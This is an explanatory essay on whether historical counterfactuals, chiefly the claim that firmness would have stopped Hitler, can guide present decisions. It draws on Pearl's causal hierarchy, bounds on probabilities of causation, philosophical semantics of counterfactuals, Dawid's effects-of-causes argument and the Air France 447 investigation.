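# Can historical counterfactuals guide action when only one history is observed?

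## What is a historical counterfactual, and how could one bear on a choice today?

A historical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event or choice had been different. A famous example is the claim that if Britain and France had stood firm against Hitler early on, there would have been no Second World War. People usually make such claims at least partly to work out what to do next time, and American presidents have cited this one as a reason to fight in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. But the 1930s happened only once, so nobody saw what would have followed if Britain and France had stood firm, and nobody can go back and test it.

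Every historical counterfactual has an antecedent, the imagined change in the past (Britain and France stand firm), and a consequent, the result that supposedly follows (no war). In *Forbidden Fruit*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2010) describes a chain of logic that joins the two. He thinks readers should judge it as they judge any historical argument, by its assumptions, reasoning and fit with the evidence.

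The grammar of a conditional can change whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first is true, since somebody shot Kennedy. The second describes a different history, in which Oswald does not fire, and is false as far as anyone knows.

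A counterfactual also depends on background facts it doesn't state. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and the room had oxygen in it. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which facts such a sentence assumes. The same problem arises when we imagine Britain standing firm, because we also have to decide whether it has rearmed and whether it has an alliance with the Soviet Union. Two people can disagree about whether firmness would have worked simply because they have pictured different Britains.

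A forecast can look like a historical counterfactual, but it concerns events that have not happened yet, so in time anyone can check it. A forecast about the result of an action can become a counterfactual if the action is not taken. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers had expectations about how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond to a blockade, an air strike or an invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade, so their expectations about the air strike and the invasion became historical counterfactuals.

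A causal generalisation, such as "firmness deters aggressors", covers many cases. It can be true in general and false for Hitler, or the other way round. Causal claims and counterfactuals are still closely related, because anyone who says that x caused y in a particular case normally assumes that y would not have happened without x. Philosophers have found counterexamples to that assumption, but even its critics accept that causation and counterfactuals are connected.

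A novelist writing an alternate history in which Germany wins the war has to keep readers interested, while a historian has to show why the consequent would have followed. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev's part in ending the Cold War. To judge it, a historian must study the other men who might have led the Soviet Union in 1985 and work out their likely policies from their past commitments, which is ordinary archival work. Some historians have still rejected counterfactuals; A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. Lebow replies that historians do so constantly without admitting it. For example, E. H. Carr, another sceptic, held that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him.

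### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three kinds, and a headache is enough to illustrate them all.

- **Seeing.** Do people who take aspirin for a headache recover sooner than people who don't? Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y (the headache goes) given that we observe x (the person took aspirin). A survey can answer it. The answer may mislead a sufferer, because the people who reach for the aspirin may be the ones with the worst headaches.
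- **Doing.** If I take aspirin, will my headache go? This is P(y | do(x)). The "do" marks an intervention, which means setting one factor to a chosen value and letting everything downstream of it respond. A randomised trial can estimate the answer, since chance, and not the severity of the headache, determines who takes the drug.
- **Imagining.** I took aspirin and my headache went. Would it have gone anyway? Pearl's notation is P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′): the probability that the result would have been y had the action been x, given that the action was in fact x′ and the result y′. Here x′ and y′ are the aspirin I took and the relief I felt, x is taking nothing, and y is relief all the same.

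A trial alone does not answer the last question because, as Pearl's undated note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains, researchers cannot rerun the experiment on the people who took the drug and see how they would have done without it. A model good enough to answer imagining questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, 2021) makes the more general point that data of one kind almost always leave the more demanding questions unanswered.

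Historical counterfactuals are imagining questions, about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A government deciding what to do this week faces a doing question, about what will happen if it acts in a certain way. Anyone who draws a lesson from history is therefore using an answer to an imagining question about one case to answer a doing question about another. They have less evidence to help them than someone treating a headache, who can rely on randomized trials, because no one has ever randomly assigned prime ministers to stand firm or concede.

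The first obstacle is that we observe only one history. At Munich in September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed to Hitler's territorial demands on Czechoslovakia. We know what Hitler did afterwards, but we cannot observe how he would have responded to a refusal. More archival work can tell us more about the history that happened, but it cannot give us a second one. The other obstacle is that we cannot intervene in the past or collect new data from it. A person with frequent headaches can skip the aspirin next time and learn from the result, but nobody can return to 1938 to change British policy, ask Hitler a new question, or measure something that went unrecorded.

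People keep drawing lessons from historical counterfactuals partly because they cannot assess a decision without comparing it to an alternative. Anyone who calls the Munich agreement a mistake is assuming that Chamberlain could have done something better. Courts reason the same way when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. There is also some evidence that the habit helps. In experiments that the psychologist Ruth Byrne describes, people who used thoughts of what might have been to make plans did better in related situations later, whereas people who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve. Foreign ministers, however, seldom face a second situation so similar to the first. Some motives for drawing these lessons are also less respectable, and Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns of "counterfactuals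 of convenience", which people construct to support an interpretation or policy they already favour.

### Four steps from the past to a choice

The route from a historical counterfactual to a present decision has four steps. For the lesson of the 1930s they run as follows.

1. **A judgement about the past case.** Had Britain and France shown that they were willing to fight, Hitler would have held back.
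2. **A causal claim that explains it.** He would have held back because aggressors advance when they expect no resistance and stop when they expect a war.
3. **Transport**, which means carrying the causal claim from the case where someone learned it to a different case. Today's adversary will respond to firmness as Hitler would have done.
4. **A choice.** We should therefore threaten force now, or use it.

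Historical counterfactuals have shaped a great deal of policy. Lebow (2010) recalls that he began studying them because American security policy in the Cold War rested on the belief that standing up to Hitler earlier would have stopped him, and treated Stalin and Khrushchev as Hitler's successors. Record (2005), in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, traces this argument through the speeches of presidents from Truman to George W. Bush. Lyndon Johnson told a biographer that by leaving Vietnam he would be "doing exactly what Chamberlain did". After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, critics of American policy reasoned similarly about the weapons Washington had earlier withheld. Duck of Minerva's *Deterrence can never fail, it can only be failed* questioned whether more anti-tank missiles in 2015 or 2016 would have deterred Putin.

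Doubts about each step add up. If someone gives each of the first three steps an 80% chance of being right, assuming the steps before it are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If any step is wrong, the 1930s are not a reason for firmness today, though it might still be the correct policy for other reasons.

### Could Britain and France have restrained Hitler?

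The judgement about the past can be wrong, or too vague to be right or wrong. "Hitler could have been stopped" is too vague because it covers at least three claims. It could mean that Hitler might have backed down, that his own generals might have overthrown him, or that Britain and France might have fought him sooner and on better terms. Churchill said in 1946 that timely action could have prevented the war "without the firing of a single shot", which is a claim about backing down or being overthrown. Richard Perle, who chaired the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board, argued in 2002 that a strike on Hitler at the time of Munich would have meant an immediate war, and that the later war was much worse. Only the claim that Hitler would have backed down supports the lesson that firmness deters, whereas Perle's argument supports fighting early.

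Lebow points out that the failure of appeasement is well established, because Britain and France tried it, while the claim that deterrence would have succeeded is a counterfactual. He still considers whether deterrence would have worked "an eminently researchable question" because of the German documents, which historians have used to look for the point after which nobody could have deterred Hitler.

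The documents are most useful when they record plans and orders. In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the German border region that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to them. According to History Today's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, the troops, some 19 battalions, were to withdraw if France acted. This is about as good as evidence for a historical counterfactual gets, because the Germans had planned their own response to the event that never came. But it is evidence about only one operation, and Hitler might have withdrawn in 1936 and returned in 1937. The plan to retreat also doesn't prove that he would have followed it.

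Motives are harder to establish. Lebow notes that documents rarely prove them beyond reasonable doubt, so historians infer them from a person's character, goals and past behaviour. For a book on Cold War crises, he and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Khrushchev had told different officials what each wanted to hear, and may never have been clear about his motives himself. It is similarly hard to say whether Hitler would have given up on war altogether or only postponed it, because that depends on his motives.

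Open archives have not brought agreement either. After 1967, Britain released most of its government papers from the period. In *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, the historian G. C. Peden finds that the camps have since tended to move further apart, and that many of their differences come from their assumptions about what other policies would have achieved. Alastair Parker thought that a close Anglo-French alliance could have drawn in other states and might have deterred Germany. Andrew Stedman examined the alternatives, including alliances and faster rearmament, and concluded that none would have deterred Germany. Record thinks that Hitler wanted war and that firmness could have done little to stop him. Peden's last chapter, *Counterfactuals and Conclusions* (2022), leaves it uncertain whether Britain could have built an effective alliance.

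British documents complicate the supposition that Chamberlain stood firm in 1938. In 1937 the Air Staff estimated that 60 days of German bombing would kill 600,000 people in Britain. When the bombing came, about 24,000 civilians died in the last four months of 1940. Chamberlain would have had to stand firm while believing something like the 1937 estimate, unless the counterfactual also changes what he believed.

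### From Hitler to other adversaries

Even if a firm stand would have made Hitler back down, the usual explanation, which is about reputation, may be wrong. It holds that each concession taught Hitler that British and French threats were empty. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) tested this against evidence of German decision-making during the crises of the 1930s. It found that German leaders believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, and that the record of kept and broken commitments did not drive their assessments. If Press is right, a stand in 1936 might well have worked, but the lesson would be to keep a strong army. It would not support fighting over a place of little value to be believed elsewhere, which was a large part of the case for the Vietnam War.

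Lebow and Stein describe deterrence as a theory of opportunity, in which adversaries look for openings and attack when they find one. They argue from case studies that leaders often resort to force out of need instead. Such leaders may attack even when the threat meant to deter them is fully credible.

Transport fails when the new case differs from the old one in a way that changes the cause's effect. Record's main objection is that later adversaries were not much like Hitler. North Vietnam's aims stopped at the borders of the former French Indochina, Stalin was far more patient, and Iraq by 2003 had been through twelve years of war and sanctions. This is persuasive, but it undermines the use of Hitler as a guide either for or against firmness. If Hitler was uniquely hard to deter, ordinary aggressors should be easier to deter, and firmness might work on them even though it would have failed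 on him.

After the missile crisis, former Kennedy officials maintained that Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer beforehand. Lebow reports that they had no evidence for this, but that it became conventional wisdom and helped shape later decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam. The officials acted on this counterfactual for decades before anything like a test was possible. Evidence that emerged under Gorbachev pointed the other way. Khrushchev seems to have sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. He feared an American invasion of Cuba and thought the navy would stop any ships he sent openly. Lebow is a longstanding critic of deterrence, however, and his own warning about motives applies to this finding too.

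The choice can be wrong even when every step before it is sound. Even if firmness would deter an adversary, the thing at stake may not be worth the risk of war, or a policy with fewer drawbacks might be enough. In his final chapter, Peden lists some possible harms of Churchill's alternative, including the sacrifice of Ethiopia to win over Italy and the risk of letting Stalin decide between peace and war. Two readers could agree on every fact about 1938 but disagree about whether the alternative was worth those harms, because they value outcomes differently. A decision can also be justified even when an analogy used to support it is bad. Record rejects the comparison between Saddam Hussein and Hitler, but he does not think this settles whether the United States should have invaded Iraq, since there was a moral and legal case for removing Saddam that did not depend on Munich.

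## What does a single observed history leave undetermined?

At Munich, Chamberlain could concede or refuse. Statisticians call the results that would follow from each possible action the potential outcomes of the case. Only one of them occurs. Chamberlain conceded, and war came within a year. The argument over appeasement is about what would have happened if he had refused, and the effect of conceding is the difference between the two outcomes.

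Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of the same case, so nobody can observe the effect of an action on it. *Statistics and Causal Inference*, by the statistician Paul Holland (1986), calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. Her teachers can see her test score at the end, but not the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme. Holland also insists that an effect is always relative to an alternative. Conceding at Munich might have made a large difference compared with an early alliance with the Soviet Union, but hardly any compared with a refusal that Britain could not back up.

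### Borrowing from other cases

In practice, people fill in the missing outcome by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch turned it on, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland calls this the scientific solution. It works if the case responds the same way at different times and the first trial does not change how it responds later, or if two separate cases are alike in every relevant way. Nobody can prove these assumptions, but they are very plausible for a lamp.

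A historian who treats the Rhineland in 1936 as a guide to Munich in 1938 is assuming that Hitler would have responded to resistance in the same way both times. That assumption is not very plausible, because Germany was better armed by 1938 and watching France do nothing in 1936 had changed Hitler.

The statistical solution gives up on the single case and uses many. Researchers assign children at random to the new or the standard programme and compare the average scores. If Y<sub>t</sub> is a child's score after the new programme (the treatment) and Y<sub>c</sub> the same child's score after the standard one (the control), and E stands for an average over all the children, then

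E(Y<sub>t</sub> − Y<sub>c</sub>) = E(Y<sub>t</sub>) − E(Y<sub>c</sub>).

The left side is the average of a difference that nobody can observe for any child, while the right side is the difference between two averages that can come from different groups of children. Random assignment keeps the comparison between the groups fair, as it does in a trial of aspirin.

The comparison gives the effect on a particular child only if the effect is the same for every child. Researchers can partly check that by comparing subgroups. If the programme helps girls more than boys, its effect is not constant, but agreement between subgroups doesn't prove that the effect is constant. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the one case of interest, however carefully researchers estimate it. That is a problem for a historian of Munich, who is asking about one case, but not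 for an official choosing a reading programme for a whole state.

### Two machines that no experiment can tell apart

More data would not solve this, even for something much simpler than a diplomatic crisis. Imagine a machine with a button and a lamp. In every round, it flips a fair coin hidden inside its case. The machine might work in either of two ways.

- **Model A.** The lamp lights if the coin lands heads. The button does nothing.
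- **Model B.** The button reverses the flip. If nobody presses it, the lamp lights on heads; if somebody does, the lamp lights on tails.

Someone who watches people use the machine for a year will see the lamp light about half the time, whether or not the button is pressed. A randomised experiment with a million rounds will show about the same. The average effect of pressing is zero under both models, and no amount of this data favours either.

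Suppose you press the button, the lamp lights, and you want to know whether it would have lit anyway. Under model A, the coin must have landed heads, so the lamp would have lit without your press. Under model B, the coin must have landed tails, so the lamp would have stayed dark. The models match on every observation and experiment but imply opposite answers to the counterfactual question.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example, borrowed from Pearl, in which a player bets on a coin. The player wins by guessing correctly in one model and wins on heads regardless of the guess in another, and there are intermediate cases too. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) explains that many models typically fit the same observations and experiments but imply different counterfactuals. More generally, *Causal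 Structure Learning* (2017) points out that we never see the hidden conditions under two different interventions at once, so any claim about how those conditions are related is untestable in principle.

However, if someone opened the case and saw how the coin landed in each round, a few rounds would be enough to tell model A from model B. Rerunning a round with the same flip but without the press would also distinguish them, which is possible for some computer programs but not for 1938. For historians, the equivalent of opening the case is finding evidence about how leaders made a decision. The German orders to withdraw from the Rhineland if France acted are valuable because they provide evidence about the mechanism that a hundred more crises in which nobody resisted would not.

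### How far a trial can narrow the answer

Most causes are less unusual than the button, and for these the data can rule out some possibilities. Suppose that in a large randomised trial 50% of patients recover with a drug and 40% recover without it. One patient took the drug and recovered. Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that she would not have recovered without it.

There are four kinds of patient: those who recover either way, those who recover only with the drug, those who recover only without it, and those who don't recover either way. The trial cannot show which kind each patient is. Here are two groups of 100 patients, either of which would produce its results.

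| Kind of patient | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 40 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 10 | 50 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 40 |
| Does not recover either way | 50 | 10 |
| **Recoveries if everyone takes it** | **50** | **50** |
| **Recoveries if nobody takes it** | **40** | **40** |

In group 1, 50 patients recover with the drug and 10 of them needed it, so PN is 10/50, or 20%. In group 2, all 50 who recover with the drug needed it, so PN is 100%. The drug helps 10 patients in group 1 and harms nobody. In group 2, it makes half the patients recover but prevents another 40 from recovering.

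In 2000 Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the limits for any such trial. Write x for taking the drug and y for recovering, with a prime for the opposite of each. Then

max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)] / P(y | x).

For this trial the lower limit is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. The upper limit is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.6, divided by 0.5, which is 1. Nobody can tighten these limits without further assumptions, because Pearl had proved in his own 1999 paper with the same main title, *Probabilities of causation*, that for every value in the range some model fits the experiment and yields that value. PN is therefore not identified here, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions are compatible with more than one value.

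PN is identified if we also assume that the drug never prevents a recovery. The row for patients who recover only without the drug is then empty, so 40 patients recover either way, 10 recover only with the drug, and PN is exactly 20%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. Epidemiologists who study harmful exposures call it "no prevention", meaning that the exposure never protects anyone from the disease.

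The monotonicity assumption is often reasonable in medicine but harder to defend in history. If conceding is the cause and war is the outcome, monotonicity means that a concession never prevents a war that a refusal would have caused. Chamberlain believed his concession would prevent such a war, so a critic who assumes monotonicity rules out his argument from the start.

Courts face the same gap, and have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk of the injury. More than doubling the risk puts the lower limit on PN above 50%, which meets the usual standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl describe this rule as conservative, because PN can be well above 50% when the risk has risen by much less. In the drug trial, PN could be 100% even though the rate rose by only a quarter.

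Sometimes a second source of data closes the gap without assuming monotonicity. In Tian and Pearl's hypothetical lawsuit, a man has died after choosing to take a drug for his symptoms. In a clinical trial, 16 in every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, which the manufacturer takes as proof that the drug is nearly harmless. But in records of patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not.

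If none of those 2,000 patients had taken the drug, 28 would have died, going by the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000. The 28 nonusers who died account for all of those deaths, so the 2 users who died would both have lived without the drug, and PN is 100%. The trial's figures alone, assuming monotonicity, would give 12.5%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the reasoning is sound. Patients' choices were evidence about their hidden condition, because the terminally ill had avoided the drug.

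Without a trial, we can usually determine less. Tian and Pearl show that records of who took a drug and who recovered put no limits on PN unless we can assume that the people who took it were otherwise like those who didn't. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) covers a related quantity, the share of people who would recover only with the drug, and records alone can't rule out that this share is zero. Knowledge of the mechanism can help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the limits by using incomplete knowledge of which factors influence which. But in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016) find that some uncertainty remains even under very strong assumptions, and they express it as a range.

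All of these results concern cases that belong to a large population. Munich was not part of an experiment and belongs to no obvious population, so a historian has to take the 50% and the 40% from other crises. Even a well-run experiment gives a range as wide as 20% to 100%, and historical evidence is less informative.

### Pearl's three steps

Anyone willing to supply a full model can get a definite answer. Pearl's 1999 paper gives a three-step procedure, whose steps he calls abduction, action and deduction. It can be applied to an example from *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, by the psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. Cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm nine times in ten, depending on the air currents. The alarm always disturbs the neighbours. On a day without an alarm, something else disturbs them one time in ten. Today somebody cooked bacon,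 the alarm went off and the neighbours were disturbed. Would they have been disturbed if the alarm had stayed silent?

1. **Infer the hidden conditions from what happened.** The alarm went off, so the air currents must have carried the smoke to it. The neighbours' annoyance is no evidence of another disturbance, since the alarm would have upset them in any case. The chance of another disturbance stays at 10%.
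2. **Change the antecedent.** Set the alarm to silent and cut its link to the bacon. Everything upstream stays as it was, so the bacon is still in the pan.
3. **Recompute what follows.** With no alarm, the neighbours are upset only if something else disturbed them. The answer is 10%.

Pearl compares evaluating a counterfactual to explaining the past, changing history just enough to fit the supposition, and predicting what would follow. The comparison describes careful historians' work well and shows where they have to go beyond their evidence.

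Suppose we apply the steps to the machine after you pressed the button and the lamp lit. Model A implies that the coin landed heads, and model B implies that it landed tails. The remaining steps are mechanical, and they give opposite answers because the two models have different equations. No data about presses and lamps could have supplied those equations. Even a correct diagram of what influences what would not be enough, as Pearl shows with a sprinkler, rain and a slippery pavement. To work out whether a pavement that is slippery now would have been slippery with the sprinkler off, we need the exact rule by which the sprinkler and the rain make it wet.

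Whether a British refusal at Munich in 1938 would have prevented war depends on the rule Hitler followed in deciding when to advance. If he meant to have his war whatever Britain did, a refusal would not have prevented it, but it would have if he advanced only when he expected no resistance. Both rules lead us to expect war after a concession, so the observed sequence fits them equally well. Historians have to choose between them using other evidence about Hitler, and the counterfactual can be no more certain than that choice.

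Changing the antecedent requires an assumption about what else would differ. Pearl keeps every hidden condition the same in the imagined history, so the air currents on the day without an alarm are those of the real day. Lucas and Kemp treat this as a matter of degree, which they call stability. At high stability the hidden conditions carry over, and at low stability the imagined day has new ones. They also allow a silent alarm to count as a clue, from which we might infer that nobody had cooked bacon. This is one reason people who imagine Chamberlain refusing can picture different Britains. If we treat the refusal as an intervention, Britain's air force and his fear of bombing stay as they were, but if we treat it as a clue, it points to a better-armed Britain.

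### Truth in the closest worlds

Philosophers have mostly asked a different question, which is what makes a counterfactual true. Goodman wanted a rule for which facts we may keep when we imagine that someone had struck a match. The natural rule, to keep the facts that would still have held if someone had struck it, is circular because it is itself stated as a counterfactual. Goodman admitted that he saw no way out of this circle.

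Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis each gave an account of when a counterfactual is true. On Stalnaker's 1968 account, which Dohrn (2020) sets out in detail in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, we take a possible world in which the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. The counterfactual is true if the consequent is true in that world. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest and required the consequent to be true in all of them.

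This explains why adding to a counterfactual's antecedent can change whether it is true. "If Britain had refused, Hitler would have backed down" could be true while "if Britain had refused and France had announced that it would not fight, Hitler would have backed down" is false. The two are consistent because the closest worlds in which France also makes that announcement are further from the actual world than the closest worlds in which Britain simply refuses.

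The answer then depends on which worlds count as close. In 1975 Kit Fine imagined that President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack. It seems obvious that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, so Lewis's theory seemed to give the wrong answer. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, followed by matching actual history exactly over as much space and time as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. The short circuit requires an extra small violation and gains only rough resemblance, so the world with the war is closer.

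In effect, Lewis keeps history as it was until shortly before the antecedent, makes a small change, and then lets events follow the laws of nature. This is close to how Pearl changes the antecedent and recomputes, though Pearl argues that his account has an advantage because it relies on mechanisms and does not need to rank worlds by similarity. The ranking also has trouble with chance. Suppose that you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet, but this assumes that the coin would still have landed heads. Lewis's ranking gives little or no weight to particular facts of this sort, and he admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Alan Hájek (2025) objects that similarity also makes implausibly specific claims true. In an example that Lucas and Kemp borrow from Jonathan Bennett, someone with four siblings could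 conclude that if they had more siblings, they would have exactly five.

For a historian, the larger drawback is that the theory defines when a counterfactual is true but gives no way to find out whether it is. We cannot observe the closest world in which Chamberlain refused, so to work out what happens there we need a view about how Hitler made decisions, as we did with Pearl's procedure.

### If some of it was chance

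The coin inside the machine had a definite result that nobody could see, but in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek considers a coin that nobody ever tosses. He thinks it is false that the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, and also false that it would have landed tails. If the toss is a matter of chance, nothing settles how it would have gone. Even if the coin were so biased that tails had a one-in-a-million chance, it might have landed tails, so it still isn't true that it would have landed heads.

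His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". Given quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that a person who jumps will not come down. He concludes that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, and so are most of the counterfactuals that people use. He accepts that it's often perfectly proper to say them.

Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads, and someone tosses it 100 million times. If that chance were enough for "would", the first toss would land heads, and so would every other toss, so all 100 million would land heads. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the chance of no tails is about 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. The same rule therefore implies that the coin would not land heads every time, which is a contradiction. A stricter threshold only means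 that the example needs more tosses.

Philosophers have resisted the conclusion in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Lewis argues that everyday counterfactuals are true in context because we rule out remote possibilities as irrelevant in ordinary conversation. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, holds that there are basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened. His view allows counterfactuals to be true but doesn't help anyone find out which ones are.

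The best practical reply is that we can act without being certain what would have happened. Hájek's argument doesn't apply to claims about chances, such as the claim that if someone had tossed the fair coin, it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads. Causal decision theorists hold that a person should weigh the possible results of an act by how likely the act is to cause them, which requires only probabilities. For a minister in 1938, it would have been enough to know that refusing Hitler's demands would cut the chance of a major war from, say, 80% to 50%, even without knowing that Hitler would back down.

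Probabilities of this kind describe each option, but they do not settle whether the choice made the difference in the case that actually occurred. Pearl points out that if an outcome stays random even when every hidden condition is fixed, the probability of necessity no longer has a unique value. The patient who took the drug and recovered was in a trial with recovery rates of 50% with the drug and 40% without it. If the drug never prevents a recovery and her luck would have been the same without it, the chance that she needed it is 20%. If her luck would have been drawn again, she would have had a 40% chance of recovering without the drug, so the chance that she needed it is 60%. The trial results would be the same in both cases, and nothing in her medical history could show which is right.

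## Does choosing well now require knowing what would have happened then?

In the drug trial, 50% of patients recovered with the drug and 40% without it. A doctor with a new patient can compare those figures, consider the side effects and the price, and decide. She doesn't need to know whether the drug cured the woman who took it last week, and she couldn't learn that from the trial.

The statistician Philip Dawid made this into a general argument in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). He holds that counterfactuals are unnecessary, and potentially misleading, for working out the likely effects of something we might do. He calls such problems "effects of causes" and contrasts them with "causes of effects", where we want to know whether an earlier action brought about something that has already happened. We need causes of effects for explanation and blame, but only effects of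 causes for decisions, because every choice concerns a future intervention.

If he is right, a government considering whether to threaten an adversary should ask how such adversaries respond to threats, rather than start from Munich and what Hitler would have done in 1938, which is a question for historians.

### Four questions about one patient

In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the case to show how the two kinds of problem differ. The women had to prove both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had done so in particular patients. They lost. The court thought the general claim arguable only for the highest dose, 80 mg, and found no proof that the drug had caused diabetes in either of the two women whose cases served as tests.

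Dawid and Musio ask four questions about one patient, Juanita. If she has started taking 80 mg of Lipitor a day, is she likely to develop diabetes? If she has developed diabetes, did she take Lipitor? If she is deciding whether to take it, should she? If she took it for three years and then developed diabetes, did the drug cause it?

The first three questions are about events that somebody does not yet know, and good data can supply probabilities for them. Juanita's decision takes two forecasts, one of her risk if she takes the drug and one of her risk if she doesn't. If Y is 1 when a patient develops diabetes and 0 when she does not, and F records whether someone has set the treatment to "drug" (1) or "no drug" (0), the decision depends on

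E(Y | F = 1) − E(Y | F = 0).

The two averages can come from different people, as in Holland's school trial, so nobody has to imagine the same woman both taking and not taking the drug. Ordinary medical records could mislead her in the same way as the aspirin survey, but better data can fix that.

Better data cannot settle the question about blame in the same way. We already know that Juanita took the drug and became ill. There is no further event to discover, but we still don't know how the drug and the illness are related. The question itself is also unclear, because "without the drug" could mean no Lipitor at all, 40 mg instead of 80, or two years instead of three.

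The machine with the hidden coin illustrates Dawid's argument in its simplest form. Models A and B imply opposite answers about the last round, but under both models the lamp has a 50% chance of lighting in the next round whether or not someone presses, so there is no reason to press. Two models that agree about every experiment will always agree about what to do in a new case, so no such choice depends on a dispute that no experiment could settle.

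Pearl and Dawid still disagree about the underlying theory. According to Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, they disagree mainly over Pearl's view that any indeterministic model can be made deterministic by adding enough hidden variables, which Dawid denies. This matters a great deal for deciding whether Lipitor harmed Juanita but little for deciding whether to prescribe it, since Dawid and Musio point out that the deterministic model can reproduce every forecast of the indeterministic one and adds nothing to them. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid describes the effects of causes as "hypothetical forecasting", but admits it annoys him that he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals for the causes of effects.

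### Replacing the sensors before anyone had explained the crash

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air-accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight almost second by second. Their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings first went wrong, although no display showed a wrong speed for much more than a minute.

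In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) used this crash to distinguish explanation from prediction. He said investigators can explain such accidents extremely well but cannot come close to predicting them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that their explanations include predictions. Investigators cannot say exactly when the next crash will happen, but when they recommend replacing the pitot tubes, they are predicting fewer accidents with the new ones. Axelrod thought their record on such predictions was quite good. Tetlock agreed, adding that engineers can test the relevant physics in laboratories, but nobody can predict a specific accident once weather and pilots are involved.

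Axelrod's prediction is about the effect of a cause, and it depended little on explaining flight 447. Earlier icing incidents had already persuaded Airbus and Air France to change the probes. Air France began replacing them on 27 April 2009, five weeks before the crash, and finished on 11 June, ten days after it. That summer Airbus advised airlines to go further and fit another manufacturer's probes. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus did so "on the basis of limited information" about the accident. European regulators made the change compulsory in August as a precaution. Search teams did not recover the flight recorders from the seabed until May 2011.

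Several things made this decision easier than most foreign policy decisions. Airbus could test probes in icing facilities and on test flights. Investigators could also learn from many other flights. The BEA studied thirteen on which an A330 or A340 had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, yet every aircraft stayed within its normal limits, so blocked probes alone do not bring an aircraft down. Mechanics can also replace probes across a whole fleet in weeks.

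It also wasn't necessary to decide which cause mattered most before fixing things. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, which included changes to pilot training, stall warnings, cockpit displays, and search and rescue. At the seminar, the advertising executive Rory Sutherland warned that people tend to blame whatever is easiest to fix. He thought the cockpit design, which lets the two pilots' control sticks cancel each other out, had a lot to do with the crash. That is a good reason to distrust a tidy explanation, but not to keep the old probes. The danger is that an airline will replace the probes and then stop looking for other causes.

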